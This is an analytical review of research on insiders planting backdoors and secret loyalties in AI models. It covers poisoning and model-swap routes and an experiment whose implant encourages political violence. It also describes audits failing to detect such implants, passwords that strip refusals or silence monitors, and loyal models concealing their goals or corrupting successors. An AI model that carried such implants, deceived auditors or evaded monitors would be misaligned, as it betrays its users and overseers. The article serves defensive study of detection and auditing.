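# Why an insider might plant a narrow conditional implant in an AI model instead of a full covert agenda

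## What can an insider plant in a model, and how do narrow and broad designs differ?

Developers shape the behavior of a large AI model by training it on data, rather than by writing rules. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Anyone who can tamper with the training can therefore change what the model does, in ways that may not show in ordinary use. An *implant* is a behavior that someone deliberately and secretly trains into a model without authorization. An *insider* is a person who misuses legitimate access to a developer's data, training code or models.

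Implants range from narrow to broad. A narrow one might make a coding model add a particular flaw whenever a particular phrase appears in its input, and do nothing else. A broad one might make the model a hidden agent of a person or government, leaving the model to decide when and how to help. Security researchers have studied narrow implants for years. Interest in broad ones owes much to *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organization Forethought, which lists hard-to-detect secret loyalties as one of three developments that could help a small group seize power.

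### Who can reach which stage of training

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers build a general-purpose model in stages. They first collect and clean a huge amount of data, much of it from the internet. In *pretraining*, they train the model on billions or trillions of these examples over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. In *post-training*, they make it useful for particular purposes by training it further on data sets chosen for the task (supervised fine-tuning) and by using reinforcement learning, which gives positive feedback for outputs they want and negative feedback for outputs they do not. They alternate training with tests until the model meets their specification. Then they connect it to filters, web access and other software, release it, and often continue fine-tuning it while people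 use it.

Outsiders can tamper with a model through pretraining because much of the data is public. They can put poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a 2025 case in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on public code repositories where a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had placed text that let users bypass the model's safeguards. They also cite a finding by Anthropic researchers that just 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

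The outsider lacks control over what happens to the poisoned text. The developer may not select it or may filter it out, and it may not shape the model as the attacker hoped. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation and leave open whether such an indirect method could instill anything as precise as a sophisticated loyalty.

Most post-training data, by contrast, comes from private sources, and tampering with it usually takes internal access. An insider can also read the filtering code to see what it catches. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also vet post-training data less strictly, because companies expect attacks from the open web and may underrate the threat from their own staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists what a rogue employee could corrupt: synthetic pretraining data (text that models write for other models to learn from),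 reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks in which a model earns its rewards), alignment data, training code, evaluations, and the AI-based evaluators that grade models. A developer would rely on the evaluations and evaluators to notice an implant, so one person with the right access might alter both the model and the tests.

Some insiders could skip the official training run with a model swap, in which they train a compromised copy elsewhere and put it in place of the legitimate weights. In Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), Davidson suspects that frontier companies audit their models but do not reliably prevent such swaps. If he is right, a swap is probably the easiest route to a secretly loyal model, because the copy that reaches customers has never been audited. Insiders could also edit the weights directly. Banerjee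 and Aarne rated this a lower priority because crude edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, leave obvious traces. That reasoning now looks weaker because, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* (November 2026), Microsoft researchers changed only a handful of a model's neurons to make it behave normally until triggered.

The line between insider and outsider is sometimes blurred. Banerjee and Aarne point out that users can nudge later training from outside the company by flooding a chatbot with favorable ratings for bad answers. Developers also buy or download material for post-training, and *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) shows how poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to a coding agent that runs an attacker's code. Still, an insider can get feedback that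 is hard to get from outside. Davidson worries that an attacker who can iterate against a company's own audits may have a very strong advantage, and suggests that companies might keep some details of those audits from most of their staff.

### Triggers, payloads and principals

A *trigger* is the input or circumstance that sets an implant off, and the *payload* is what the model does in response. A *backdoor* links a fixed trigger to a payload the attacker chose in advance. It is the clearest example of a *narrow conditional implant*, which acts only under a tightly limited condition and otherwise leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

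The trigger need not be a secret phrase. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield, then fails to engage. Getting the trigger in front of the deployed model is called *delivery*. In the drone scenario, someone has to paint the marking, but sometimes the victims deliver the trigger themselves. In another of their scenarios, a coding agent inserts exploitable bugs whenever it detects signs of an American software project, so its American customers supply the trigger through their ordinary work.

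The *principal* is the person, company or state whose interests an implant serves. A *secret loyalty* is an undisclosed, deliberately trained disposition to advance a particular principal's interests, and it may be narrow or broad. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) contrasts secret loyalties with overt ones, such as a preference that a developer writes into its published rules for the model. Public scrutiny, market pressure and governance can perhaps deal with overt loyalties. A loyalty can also arise by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that something like this may have happened when xAI's model Grok looked up Elon Musk's views before answering a question. If nobody planted that habit, it is not an implant, even if it looks like one from outside.

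A *covert agenda* is a hidden goal that the model pursues across situations, choosing when and how to act. A broad secret loyalty is a covert agenda that serves a principal. If an extremist managed to train an ideology into a model, that would be a covert agenda without a principal.

In the post *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon (2026) distinguishes backdoors from loyalties by what the attacker specifies. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses both the trigger and the behavior at training time, and the model then carries out a learned association, something like a reflex. For a loyalty, the attacker specifies a goal, and the model works out how to serve it in each new situation.

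Real designs can fall between these. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define a narrow secret loyalty as an objective that favors a specific principal A and that a private activation condition switches on. They treat it as a shift in probabilities. If c is the condition, the definition amounts to this:

- when c is present, P(output favors A) is measurably higher in the trained model than in the original;
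- when c is absent, the two models behave alike.

They also require that someone installs the loyalty before deployment, that the model does not reveal it, and that the loyalty causes harm when active. The two conditions on probability correspond to two measurable quantities. The *activation rate* is the share of cases meeting the intended condition in which the implant acts. A *misfire* is an implant acting when its intended condition is absent. To measure these, Lamerton and Roger built *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad property to study it. They then tried to expose them with *black-box audits*, which test a model only through its inputs and outputs.

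Sources differ on what counts as a backdoor. In the forum post that presents the same work, secret loyalties are "a specific kind of backdoor", whereas Kwon separates the two. Kwon's usage is better for comparing an attacker's options, because calling every implant with a condition attached a backdoor obscures an important difference, which is whether the attacker or the model picks the action.

### Activation breadth and action breadth

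Lamerton and Roger place backdoors, narrow loyalties and full loyalties on a single scale. They call it payload generality, but they describe moving along it as activating in a wider set of circumstances. The range of circumstances in which an implant activates is separate from the range of things it can do once active. An implant can activate only on one password and then take any action, or it can always be active and do only one thing.

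Kwon and colleagues distinguish activation breadth from action breadth. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations that activate the implant. It runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker defined to what Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, calls "continuous, model-assessed context". *Action breadth* is how much the model chooses its own actions once the implant is active. It runs from one act that the attacker fixed beforehand to whatever the model judges best.

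AI agents that buy things online already exist. Suppose a company uses a purchasing assistant that collects quotes, compares them and recommends a supplier, and an insider at the model's developer has secretly trained it to favor Tarnbrook, a fictional seller of office furniture. Combining the two dimensions gives four versions of the assistant.

| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
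|---|---|---|
| **A narrow trigger sets it off** | *Fixed favor*: when a request carries a certain order code, the assistant puts Tarnbrook at the top of the shortlist. All other requests get an honest comparison. | *Unlocked agent*: the same order code makes the assistant work for Tarnbrook until the job is done, by whatever means suit that job. |
| **Almost any situation sets it off** | *Constant tilt*: the assistant adds the same small bonus to Tarnbrook's score in every comparison. | *Standing agent*: the assistant looks for openings to help Tarnbrook in everything it does, and holds back when it judges that someone might notice. |

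The fixed favor is an ordinary backdoor. The unlocked agent has the same trigger, but nobody can specify in advance what it will do. It might reword one buyer's requirements until only Tarnbrook's chairs meet them, and emphasize a rival's late deliveries to another buyer who cares about speed.

The constant tilt has received the least attention as a form of loyalty. The closest thing in the literature is what Banerjee and Aarne call systematic ideological bias, such as a model that leans toward the Chinese Communist Party on every political topic. They consider it the least concerning form of subversion because an evaluator can uncover it by prompting the model repeatedly on sensitive subjects. An evaluator could likewise detect a large enough bonus for Tarnbrook by giving the assistant identical quotes with the suppliers' names swapped. The standing agent is a full covert agenda, and it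 would act on more than shortlists. If asked to draft the company's rules for choosing suppliers, it might write rules that suit Tarnbrook.

An attacker can also choose any design between these extremes. An assistant that favored Tarnbrook only when the customer was a hospital would need no code to activate it, but would behave normally for everyone else. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained is also intermediate. The model has to judge whether there is evidence that the user holds extreme views which, if acted on, would help a certain politician. The payload is always encouragement to act, but the model words it to fit the conversation.

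### Davidson's three cases

Some months before Kwon and colleagues published the two-dimensional scheme, Davidson described in a rough research note the three attacks that concern him most. He thinks they become potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research and development. All three fit the scheme, though one fits awkwardly.

In the first case, a model has a secret loyalty and pursues its hidden goal all the time, without needing a password and with a full understanding of its own situation. This is the standing agent, which is broad on both dimensions. Davidson worries that once AI does nearly all the work of AI research, a loyal model could tamper with the training of its successors so that they share the loyalty, until every system the company makes serves the same principal.

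The second case is a secret loyalty unlocked by a password. Like the unlocked agent, it is narrow in activation and broad in action. Davidson supposes that an insider slips the password into the company's code or into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's request. Copies of the model that see the password pass it on to other copies, and soon most of them are active. The scheme still classes the password as a narrow trigger, because activation breadth describes what the model responds to and not how many copies receive it. But an attacker who can spread the password widely gets something close to an always-active loyalty from a design that was inactive during testing. Kwon notes that defenders can look for this hybrid's trigger as they would with a backdoor, but that once active it shows the same goal-directed reasoning as any other loyalty.

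The third is a password that only removes safeguards. After seeing it, the model becomes "helpful-only", meaning that it follows later instructions without refusing harmful ones. Activation is narrow, and the design also falls on the backdoor's side in action breadth, because the payload, the end of refusals, is fixed in advance and the person typing supplies the goals. Its consequences are much more varied than a backdoor's usually are, however, because the instructions can be anything and a model carrying out a long task will choose many of the steps itself. It also lacks a principal in the strict sense, since it serves whoever holds the password. A purchasing assistant with this implant would drop the company's spending rules on seeing the code and then buy whatever the requester asked for, from Tarnbrook or anyone else. Pliny's tampering with DeepSeek's model was an early, crude example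 of a similar approach.

Davidson finds this third attack "a lot less worrying" than the two loyalties, but he thinks it may be much harder to defend against. He also considers it the easiest to carry out, and suggests that researchers start with it when they test companies that keep tamper-proof records of all their training data. An insider could still do harm by using the password on the models that monitor staff and other AI systems, to stop them from reporting the attack.

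### What narrowness buys and what it costs

The fixed favor for Tarnbrook can go unnoticed through months of testing, because a tester would have to use the order code by chance to see anything wrong. For the same reason, it does nothing for Tarnbrook until someone gets the code into a customer's request, and the insider may have left the developer by then or may have no access to the customer. Even when the favor works, it does only the one thing the insider thought of.

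The standing agent needs nobody to trigger it, and it can use opportunities the insider never foresaw. But every action it takes produces evidence, and it can act anywhere, including in front of an auditor. It also requires a much more capable model, which has to know who Tarnbrook is and what would help the firm, and judge when helping is safe. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of early 2026 still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this sort of scheming, but expected models might acquire them in the near future.

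Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is most concerned about the edges of Kwon and colleagues' diagram where at least one of the two dimensions is at its broadest. The working demonstrations of loyalty so far are mostly narrow, and it is unclear whether current methods can produce the broader variants. An insider today would have to choose between a narrow design that researchers have shown to work but that needs a trigger, and a broad design that needs no trigger but that nobody has shown to work. The choice depends on quantities that researchers have begun to measure, starting with how reliably each kind of implant takes hold.

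## What happened when researchers built a backdoor and a loyalty side by side?

In May 2026 Lamerton and Roger published a study, revised in June, in which they trained a backdoor and a narrow secret loyalty into the same model by the same method. The backdoor took hold almost immediately and then worked every time. The loyalty took far more training and worked about 70% of the time. The two implants differed in several ways at once, and neither was a full covert agenda, so the study doesn't show that implants get harder to install as they get broader, though that may be true.

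### The two implants

Lamerton and Roger used three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, which the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. The models have 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, so they are small next to the models that leading companies deploy. Lamerton and Roger installed the implants by supervised fine-tuning after the models had finished their normal training.

The loyalty is the one described earlier, in which the model encourages users with extreme views to act on them when that would help a certain politician, a real person whom the paper calls A. The model encourages even violence and sabotage, and may suggest steps. It advises users who merely feel helpless about A's latest troubles on lawful advocacy, and it refuses extremists who support a different politician.

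The backdoor is much simpler than the loyalty. When one fixed, rather odd sentence appears in the input, the model replies with a fixed sentence declaring love for A. The researchers built the backdoor only at the 7B size.

To test the loyalty, they had one AI model write new conversations after using other models to write the training data, so that the implant could not succeed just by recognizing familiar text. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read each conversation turn by turn and counted the loyalty as active if any reply showed it. They report three rates:

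- The activation rate comes from 200 conversations that met the condition.
- *Activation selectivity* is 1 minus the share of 200 conversations in which the loyalty acted although the user was not an extremist on A's side.
- *Principal selectivity* is 1 minus the share of 100 conversations in which it acted for an extremist who supported someone else.

Each selectivity is therefore one minus the misfire rate on near misses, which are harder to get right than everyday requests.

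They also measured how much the training had changed the model on ordinary inputs. At each point in a reply, a model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the original model gives token v the probability P(v) and the trained model gives it Q(v), the *KL divergence* at that point is the sum of P(v) × log(P(v)/Q(v)) over all tokens. They averaged this over replies in a collection of real chatbot conversations. Identical models score zero. A score of 0.005 means, roughly, that the trained model gives the words the original model chooses a probability half a percent lower than the original does.

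### How reliably each implant took hold

The table gives results for every loyal model. It includes a 7B control that Lamerton and Roger trained on a simpler data set, and three 7B versions they trained on the poisoned conversations mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary chat.

| Loyal model | Activation rate | Activation selectivity | Principal selectivity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
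| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 |
| 7B, simpler training | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 0.0052 |
| 7B, 12.5% poisoned data | 61.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0206 |
| 7B, 6.25% poisoned data | 64.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0238 |
| 7B, 3.125% poisoned data | 55.5% | 100% | 100% | 0.0239 |

The three main models activate at almost the same rate despite a twentyfold difference in size. Each rate has a margin of error of six or seven percentage points, so size could still have a modest effect. Dilution did not stop the loyalty from installing, but the researchers diluted the poisoned conversations by adding ordinary data while keeping the model's total exposure to them about constant. The dilution results therefore cannot show whether a loyalty would install with much less exposure.

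The 7B model began responding to the backdoor's fixed sentence between 640 and 832 training samples, and by 896 it responded every time. Training for the loyalty used the full file of about 60,000 conversations, about 67 times as many, but the loyalty still failed to appear in about three in ten of the cases where it could have.

That ratio exaggerates the difference because the backdoor was not yet precise at 896 samples. Its misfire rate peaked at 21% at around 1,024 samples, so the model had learned to produce the payload before it learned when to withhold it. The rate fell to 1% only by 16,000 samples. For an implant that both works and rarely misfires, the gap is closer to fourfold. Even this comparison is loose, since the loyalty's misfires come from conversations designed to resemble the real condition.

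The 60,000 figure also calls for caution. Lamerton and Roger write that the loyalty "requires" the full file, but they show a learning curve only for the backdoor. Without one for the loyalty, readers can't tell whether it reached 70% long before the end or was still improving when training stopped.

Claude's scoring adds a smaller uncertainty. The researchers labeled 50 conversations by hand and agreed with Claude on 45. In the other five, Claude had wrongly marked a loyalty as present, so the true activation rate is probably a little below 70%. Claude also refused to score some of the more violent exchanges, which could have lowered the measured rate by at most 3.5 points.

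How selective the loyalty looks also depends on the test. In the forum post that first described the work, Lamerton and Roger tested the three main models on conversations that resembled the training data. The models activated in 85% to 93% of the cases where they should, and activation selectivity was only 73% to 85%. On the less familiar conversations in the paper, the models activated less often both when they should and when they shouldn't. A model that reacts less to unfamiliar text will look more selective even if it has not learned a sharper condition, so the scores of 97.5% and above in the table may reflect the test as much as the implant. The 32B model also looked the most selective in the earlier test, and they suggested in the post that precision grows with size, but that advantage disappeared in the newer test.

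### A loyalty that spread

The control with simpler training activated slightly more often, at 77%, but it misfired far more. It acted in 5 of 100 conversations when the user held no extreme view, and in 39 of 100 when the user held extreme views against A. Lamerton and Roger conclude that the model had learned to respond to extreme content about A, whichever side the user was on. Such an implant would serve a politician poorly because it might encourage the politician's enemies.

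The behavior also spread to other politicians, in 19 of 100 conversations by Claude's count. Claude over-counted most in this group, and the researchers put the true figure closer to 13. The model acted for one alternative politician in 9 of 17 conversations and for another in none of 11. The politicians who benefited most resembled A politically, which suggests a loyalty to a kind of politician more than to one man, though the counts for each politician are tiny.

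The researchers had to train the implant to be narrow, which matters for the choice between narrow and broad designs. The simpler procedure produced an implant that activated more widely, but this was of no use to an attacker. The model did the same thing in the wrong conversations, where a victim or a tester could notice, and found no new ways to help A. This pattern is relevant to the misfires that other researchers have measured in quite different kinds of implants.

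### What the audits found

Lamerton and Roger gave their auditors five levels of knowledge, from almost none to everything. The static tests used prepared prompts, including direct questions about the model's loyalty, pre-written beginnings of its answer, text without the chat format, and setups that let the model write both sides of a conversation. The automated audits used Petri, an AI agent from Anthropic that plays a role over many turns and tries to draw out bad behavior. The table covers the three main models and the control with simpler training.

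| What the auditor knew | Success of static tests | Automated audits with Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Loyal and original models look alike |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Loyal and original models look alike |
| The condition, but not the principal | 0% | Loyal and original models look alike |
| The principal, but not the condition | 0–17%, depending on model and technique | Loyal and original models look alike |
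| Both | 0–33%, depending on model and technique | Loyal behavior in 40–70% of audits |

In the third row, an auditor who knew the condition still found nothing, while one who knew only the principal's name sometimes succeeded. This is probably because the condition requires the user's views to help A, so an auditor who does not know who A is cannot recreate the situation. For defenders, a list of likely beneficiaries may therefore be more useful than a list of likely triggers, at least for loyalties of this type.

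The zeros rest on few samples and a strict standard. Each technique got 30 attempts per model at each level of knowledge, and zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as 11%. Pooling the five techniques gives zero in 150, which lowers that limit to about 2%. A static attempt counted as a success only if the model revealed the right politician, condition and behavior. The researchers had good reason to be strict, because models under pressure often invent secret loyalties. Claude flagged 106 static transcripts as successes, but the researchers accepted only 71 after reading them by hand. In the round that Lamerton and Roger had reported earlier, with 10 attempts each, direct questioning never worked. With 30 attempts, it worked 7% to 17% of the time once the auditor knew the name, so conclusions about which technique is best could easily change again with more data.

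At the highest level of knowledge, Petri elicited loyal behavior from the 1.5B, 7B and 32B models in 40%, 50% and 40% of its 20 audits each, and from the control in 70%. It also got loyal-looking answers from untampered models. The original 1.5B model gave them in 70% of audits, more often than its loyal counterpart. In an example from the forum post, the untampered model first advises against violence, then makes harmful suggestions after Petri replies that its ideas are too slow and weak. The planted loyalty makes a model comply with a dangerous request, and a small model with weak safeguards sometimes complies anyway. An auditor who saw only such an answer could not tell a planted loyalty from poor safety training.

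Lamerton and Roger could separate the two by comparing politicians. When they repeated the fully informed audit of the 7B model with four other names in place of A, the scores for A stood out on three of Petri's four scales. A static version gave a similar result, with success in 18% of attempts for A and 4% to 8% for the others. This comparison can confirm a suspicion once a defender has a suspect. Without one, the number of audits grows quickly because the defender has to test every candidate principal with every candidate condition. With 50 of each and 20 audits per pair, that would be 50,000 audits.

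Even with full information, the loyalty was weak under Petri. The main models' activation rate fell from about 70% in the prepared conversations to between 40% and 50%. Of the three models with diluted poison, two never activated and the third activated in 3 of 20 audits. Lamerton and Roger suggest three reasons: the models may be too small to generalize, the training conversations may not have been good enough, and the training that made the loyalty selective may also have weakened it. They think a well-resourced attacker could close the gap.

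The loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* escaped detection partly because it often failed to activate, even when an auditor set up exactly the right situation. It would presumably fail for many real extremists as well, so the weakness that helped hide it would also make it less useful to the attacker.

Other researchers have had similar trouble with model organisms. The appendix to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a screening of 13 organisms from the AuditBench collection, of which only 7 passed. To pass, an organism had to show its hidden behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. The way researchers train an organism also affects how easy it is to find. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), black-box audits succeeded more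 often on organisms that put their planted bias into words (a correlation of 0.79), and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that what interpretability tools can read from an organism depends strongly on its training. The low detection rates here therefore apply to this particular set of models, and a different team building the same loyalty might get different results.

Larger tests may follow. Participants in a public challenge can access a gated model of the same 7B size, *Alamerton/sl-organism-a-7b* on Hugging Face, and try to work out whether it hides a secret loyalty and, if so, what triggers it.

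### Checking the training data

The most successful check examined the data sets instead of the finished model. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each data set and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. In the data set with 12.5% poisoned conversations, 5 of the 7 that received the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was 3 of 5, and at 3.125% it was 1 of 3. The other two at 3.125% were ordinary chats with explicit content.

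These numbers are small, and they measure how many of the alarms were genuine, not how many poisoned conversations the monitor caught. At 12.5%, a sample of 100 should contain about a dozen poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. That hardly matters if a single example should start a full investigation, as Lamerton and Roger argue in the forum post. They reason that a transcript in which a model gives practical guidance for political violence has no innocent explanation in post-training data.

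Much of this success comes from the payload, since encouragement to political violence is alarming to read. The backdoor's reply, a declaration of love for a politician, is odd but harmless. A loyalty that steered purchases or slanted policy advice might leave training data that looks equally harmless. Lamerton and Roger do not report running the monitor on the backdoor's data, and they warn that attackers may learn to write poisoned data that no monitor recognizes. The monitor also needs to see the data, which an insider may be able to prevent. In the abstract in their conference listing, they describe data monitoring and audits of a model's internals as likely necessary complements to black-box tests.

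### Why the two implants differed

Lamerton and Roger included the backdoor as a control. It needed fewer than a thousand samples, so their training method can install a simple implant quickly. If the backdoor had also needed tens of thousands, the method itself might have explained the loyalty's slow progress. Lamerton and Roger attribute the remaining gap to the complexity of the loyalty's payload.

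The experiment cannot show that the harder payload alone made the loyalty slower to learn, because the condition was harder too. The backdoor's trigger is a string of words, which the model only has to recognize. For the loyalty, the model has to judge from a conversation whether the user is an extremist, whom the user wants to help, and whether the planned action would help them. Either difference could have slowed learning, and both probably did.

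The researchers do not discuss another difference between the two implants. Qwen's developers trained it to refuse requests for help with violence, so the loyalty's payload has to overcome earlier training, while the backdoor's sentence about loving a politician does not. Some of the 60,000 samples may have gone toward training away refusals. If so, the results would overstate how hard it is to install a loyalty with a harmless-looking payload, such as a preference for one supplier of office furniture.

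Two more implants would help show whether the condition or the payload made the loyalty slower to install. One would pair the backdoor's fixed sentence with the loyalty's payload, and the other would pair the loyalty's condition with the backdoor's one-sentence reply. If the first installed as quickly as the backdoor, the condition would be the likely cause of the delay, and if it installed as slowly as the loyalty, the payload would be. A harmless payload of similar length could then show how much the refusals matter. None of this would need a larger model than the 7B one.

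The comparison also covers only installation. The study reports audits only of the loyal models and their untouched originals, so it does not measure how often the same auditors would have found the backdoor. It is sometimes useful as evidence that narrow implants are hard to detect with black-box tests, but it does not show which of the two designs is harder to detect that way.

Neither design comes close to an agent that pursues a goal on its own initiative. In the forum post, Lamerton and Roger describe the loyalty's behaviors as "pre-defined rather than freely chosen by the model". The model does not look for opportunities, weigh the risk of exposure or think of other ways to help A. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* claims that people can already train loyalties that evade black-box audits into open-weight models, and that claim is fair for loyalties this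 narrow.

For broader loyalties, the evidence is indirect. A full agenda may not need more training than the narrow loyalty, even though the narrow loyalty needed more than the backdoor. The model would not have to learn a tight condition, which was one of the hard parts, and a more capable model might already have much of the judgment that the 7B model had to learn from examples. Forethought's summary of the research agenda lists model organisms that span both dimensions of breadth as work still to do. *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, a page about the research stream the two run at the MATS training program, describes catastrophic secret loyalties as something that may become possible in the future.

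## What does a broad agenda demand of the attacker and of the model?

The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained is triggered by one kind of user and produces one kind of behavior. An insider who wanted the standing agent, which looks for ways to help Tarnbrook in everything it does, would have to give the model a goal, not just a response. That goal would have to survive the developer's later training, and the model would have to be able to pursue it without getting caught. A backdoor requires less in each of these respects. However, installing a goal may be easier than it first seems, and during 2026 models gained many of the abilities they would need to pursue one covertly. The backdoor's clearest advantage seems to be that it is more likely to survive later training.

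### How little data a simple backdoor needs

The figure of 250 malicious documents comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They counted it as a success if the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how improbable text is, by more than 50. With 250 documents, the rise ended above 200 for every model size, while with 100 the backdoor failed.

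Souly and colleagues found that the share of training data an attacker controls hardly matters. Their 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the backdoor needed.

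So an insider gains nothing by picking a smaller model, at least for a backdoor this simple. Gibberish is about the easiest payload to teach, since the model only has to learn one association and needs no judgment. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German, but left open whether more complex behaviors need more data.

### Knowing about loyalty and being loyal

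In his post on how loyalties differ from backdoors, Kwon argues that a loyal model must represent a principal, understand what would advance that principal's interests in many different contexts, and pursue the goal in situations absent from training. He expects this to take substantially more poisoned data than a backdoor, because it resembles the hard problem of teaching a model any robust goal, but he doesn't estimate how much more. If he is right, the amount of poisoned data needed for a backdoor would not be enough to instill an agenda, and adding more would give data filters more to catch.

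A reader disagreed strongly in the comments, giving the example of a model that is simply told, with no training, that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party. Pretraining has already taught the model what the party is, roughly what it wants, and how a secret supporter would behave. That pretraining included many texts by advertisers, propagandists and disgruntled employees who push an agenda while trying to look neutral. On this view, the attacker's training only has to elicit a pattern the model already has and overcome the developer's training to be a helpful, honest assistant.

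The commenter made one exception, for principals the model has never heard of, such as an invented pipefitters' union. Tarnbrook would be another example, since a model that knows nothing about the firm would need to learn who owns it, what it sells and who its rivals are. The exception could matter especially for insiders, because an employee who wanted a model to serve him personally would usually be far more obscure than a government.

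The commenter's best evidence is *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, which Betley and colleagues released in December 2025. They fine-tuned a model on harmless-looking biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, without including his name. The model then answered as Hitler under a set condition and as its normal self otherwise, though nobody had taught it what Hitler believed. Banerjee and Aarne highlight another result from that work, in which a model generalized to both a trigger and a malicious behavior that were not in its training data.

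Kwon conceded that a frontier model doesn't need to learn who the principal is, but maintained that it must acquire a disposition to pursue the principal's interests. He denied that the Hitler result shows such a disposition, because imitating a well-known person on cue is very different from reasoning about consequences in order to serve someone. In his example, an attacker trains a model on conversations in which it gives unusually frank advice to users who want to help the party. It is uncertain whether the model would then act for the party while writing code for an American military drone program, because nothing in the advice conversations resembles that job. The commenter replied that a secretly loyal assistant seems no more complex a character than Hitler, and suggested doing the training to settle the question.

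The dispute is partly about words. A model that plays a loyal agent consistently enough to help its principal in every setting has a covert agenda for all practical purposes, whatever is going on inside it. The important question is whether the role holds up in unfamiliar settings and over long tasks, where the model has to plan and sometimes wait. The Hitler experiment doesn't test that. Lamerton and Roger's sample counts don't settle it either. They used tens of thousands of samples for the loyalty and under a thousand for the backdoor, but much of the loyalty training taught the model when to hold back.

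A broad agenda might need far more poisoned data than the gibberish backdoor, but volume alone would not stop an insider who can write directly to the training data. If the agenda took a hundred times as many documents, the insider would need 25,000. At the average length that Souly and colleagues used, these would come to about 42 million tokens, or 0.016% of the training data for the largest model in their study. Each extra document would still give a monitor another chance to notice.

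### Choosing the goal and checking that it took

The attacker also has to decide exactly what goal the model should have. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that anyone inserting a particular goal must solve a version of the alignment problem, which is getting a model to have the goals its makers intend. The attacker succeeds only if the model ends up with the intended goal, while defenders lose if it ends up with any dangerous hidden goal. Both can therefore lose, for example if an attacker hands power to a model that turns out to have a different goal. This risk should deter careful attackers, although the article warns that some would accept a 90% chance of that outcome for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

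Loyalty is also a vague goal. It doesn't specify whether the standing agent should do what Tarnbrook's managers ask or what would be best for the firm, or whether it should serve the old or new owners if a rival buys Tarnbrook. A principal's interests change, so the model needs some way to keep up with them, which probably means communicating with the principal and recognizing when a message is genuine. The insider who plants the fixed favor can ignore these problems, because the order code puts Tarnbrook first on the shortlist whoever owns the company.

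A broad agenda is also harder to check. An insider can test a backdoor by entering the trigger and reading the reply, but no single reply shows that a model will still be loyal next year in a job nobody has given it yet. A model that denies its loyalty to auditors may also deny it to the insider who planted it. Banerjee sees a possible opening for defenders here, since attackers will want a way to confirm that the loyalty took hold, and defenders might find it too.

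### How far researchers have got toward a broad agenda

In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the post summarizing their paper, Kwon and colleagues left open whether current methods could produce anything broader than the narrow loyalties. Several projects have now gone partway toward broader ones, each in a different way.

*Constitutional AI Widens Narrow Secret Loyalty of LLMs* describes the project closest to a broader loyalty. Researchers took Lamerton and Roger's smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained it further with feedback from an AI judge. They sorted its responses into five kinds of sabotage, such as motivating a user or damaging an opponent's reputation, and measured the spread as an entropy, H = −Σ p × log p, where p is the share of responses in each category. H is zero when every response is of one kind and rises as the responses spread out. After the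 further training, H rose from 0.54 to 0.81. The final model used all five categories, including reputational damage, which the original never used.

That does widen action breadth, but only to a limited extent. The same narrow condition still switched the loyalty on, and the model still acted only by replying to users who had started a conversation. Producing more varied text is also different from choosing actions because they would work. The researchers tested one small model and one principal, and they relied on an AI judge for almost every measurement, which they call probably the weakest part of their method.

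Other models act in a broad range of situations. ShayanShamsi's *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* is a collection of small models released on Hugging Face. Some favor one soft-drink brand over its rival whenever the subject comes up, with wording that fits the conversation, and another rates *Shrek* as the greatest film ever made. The description gives no activation or misfire rates, so the collection shows that someone has tried broad activation but not how well it works. The models are also deliberately harmless, and favoring a soft drink requires no planning.

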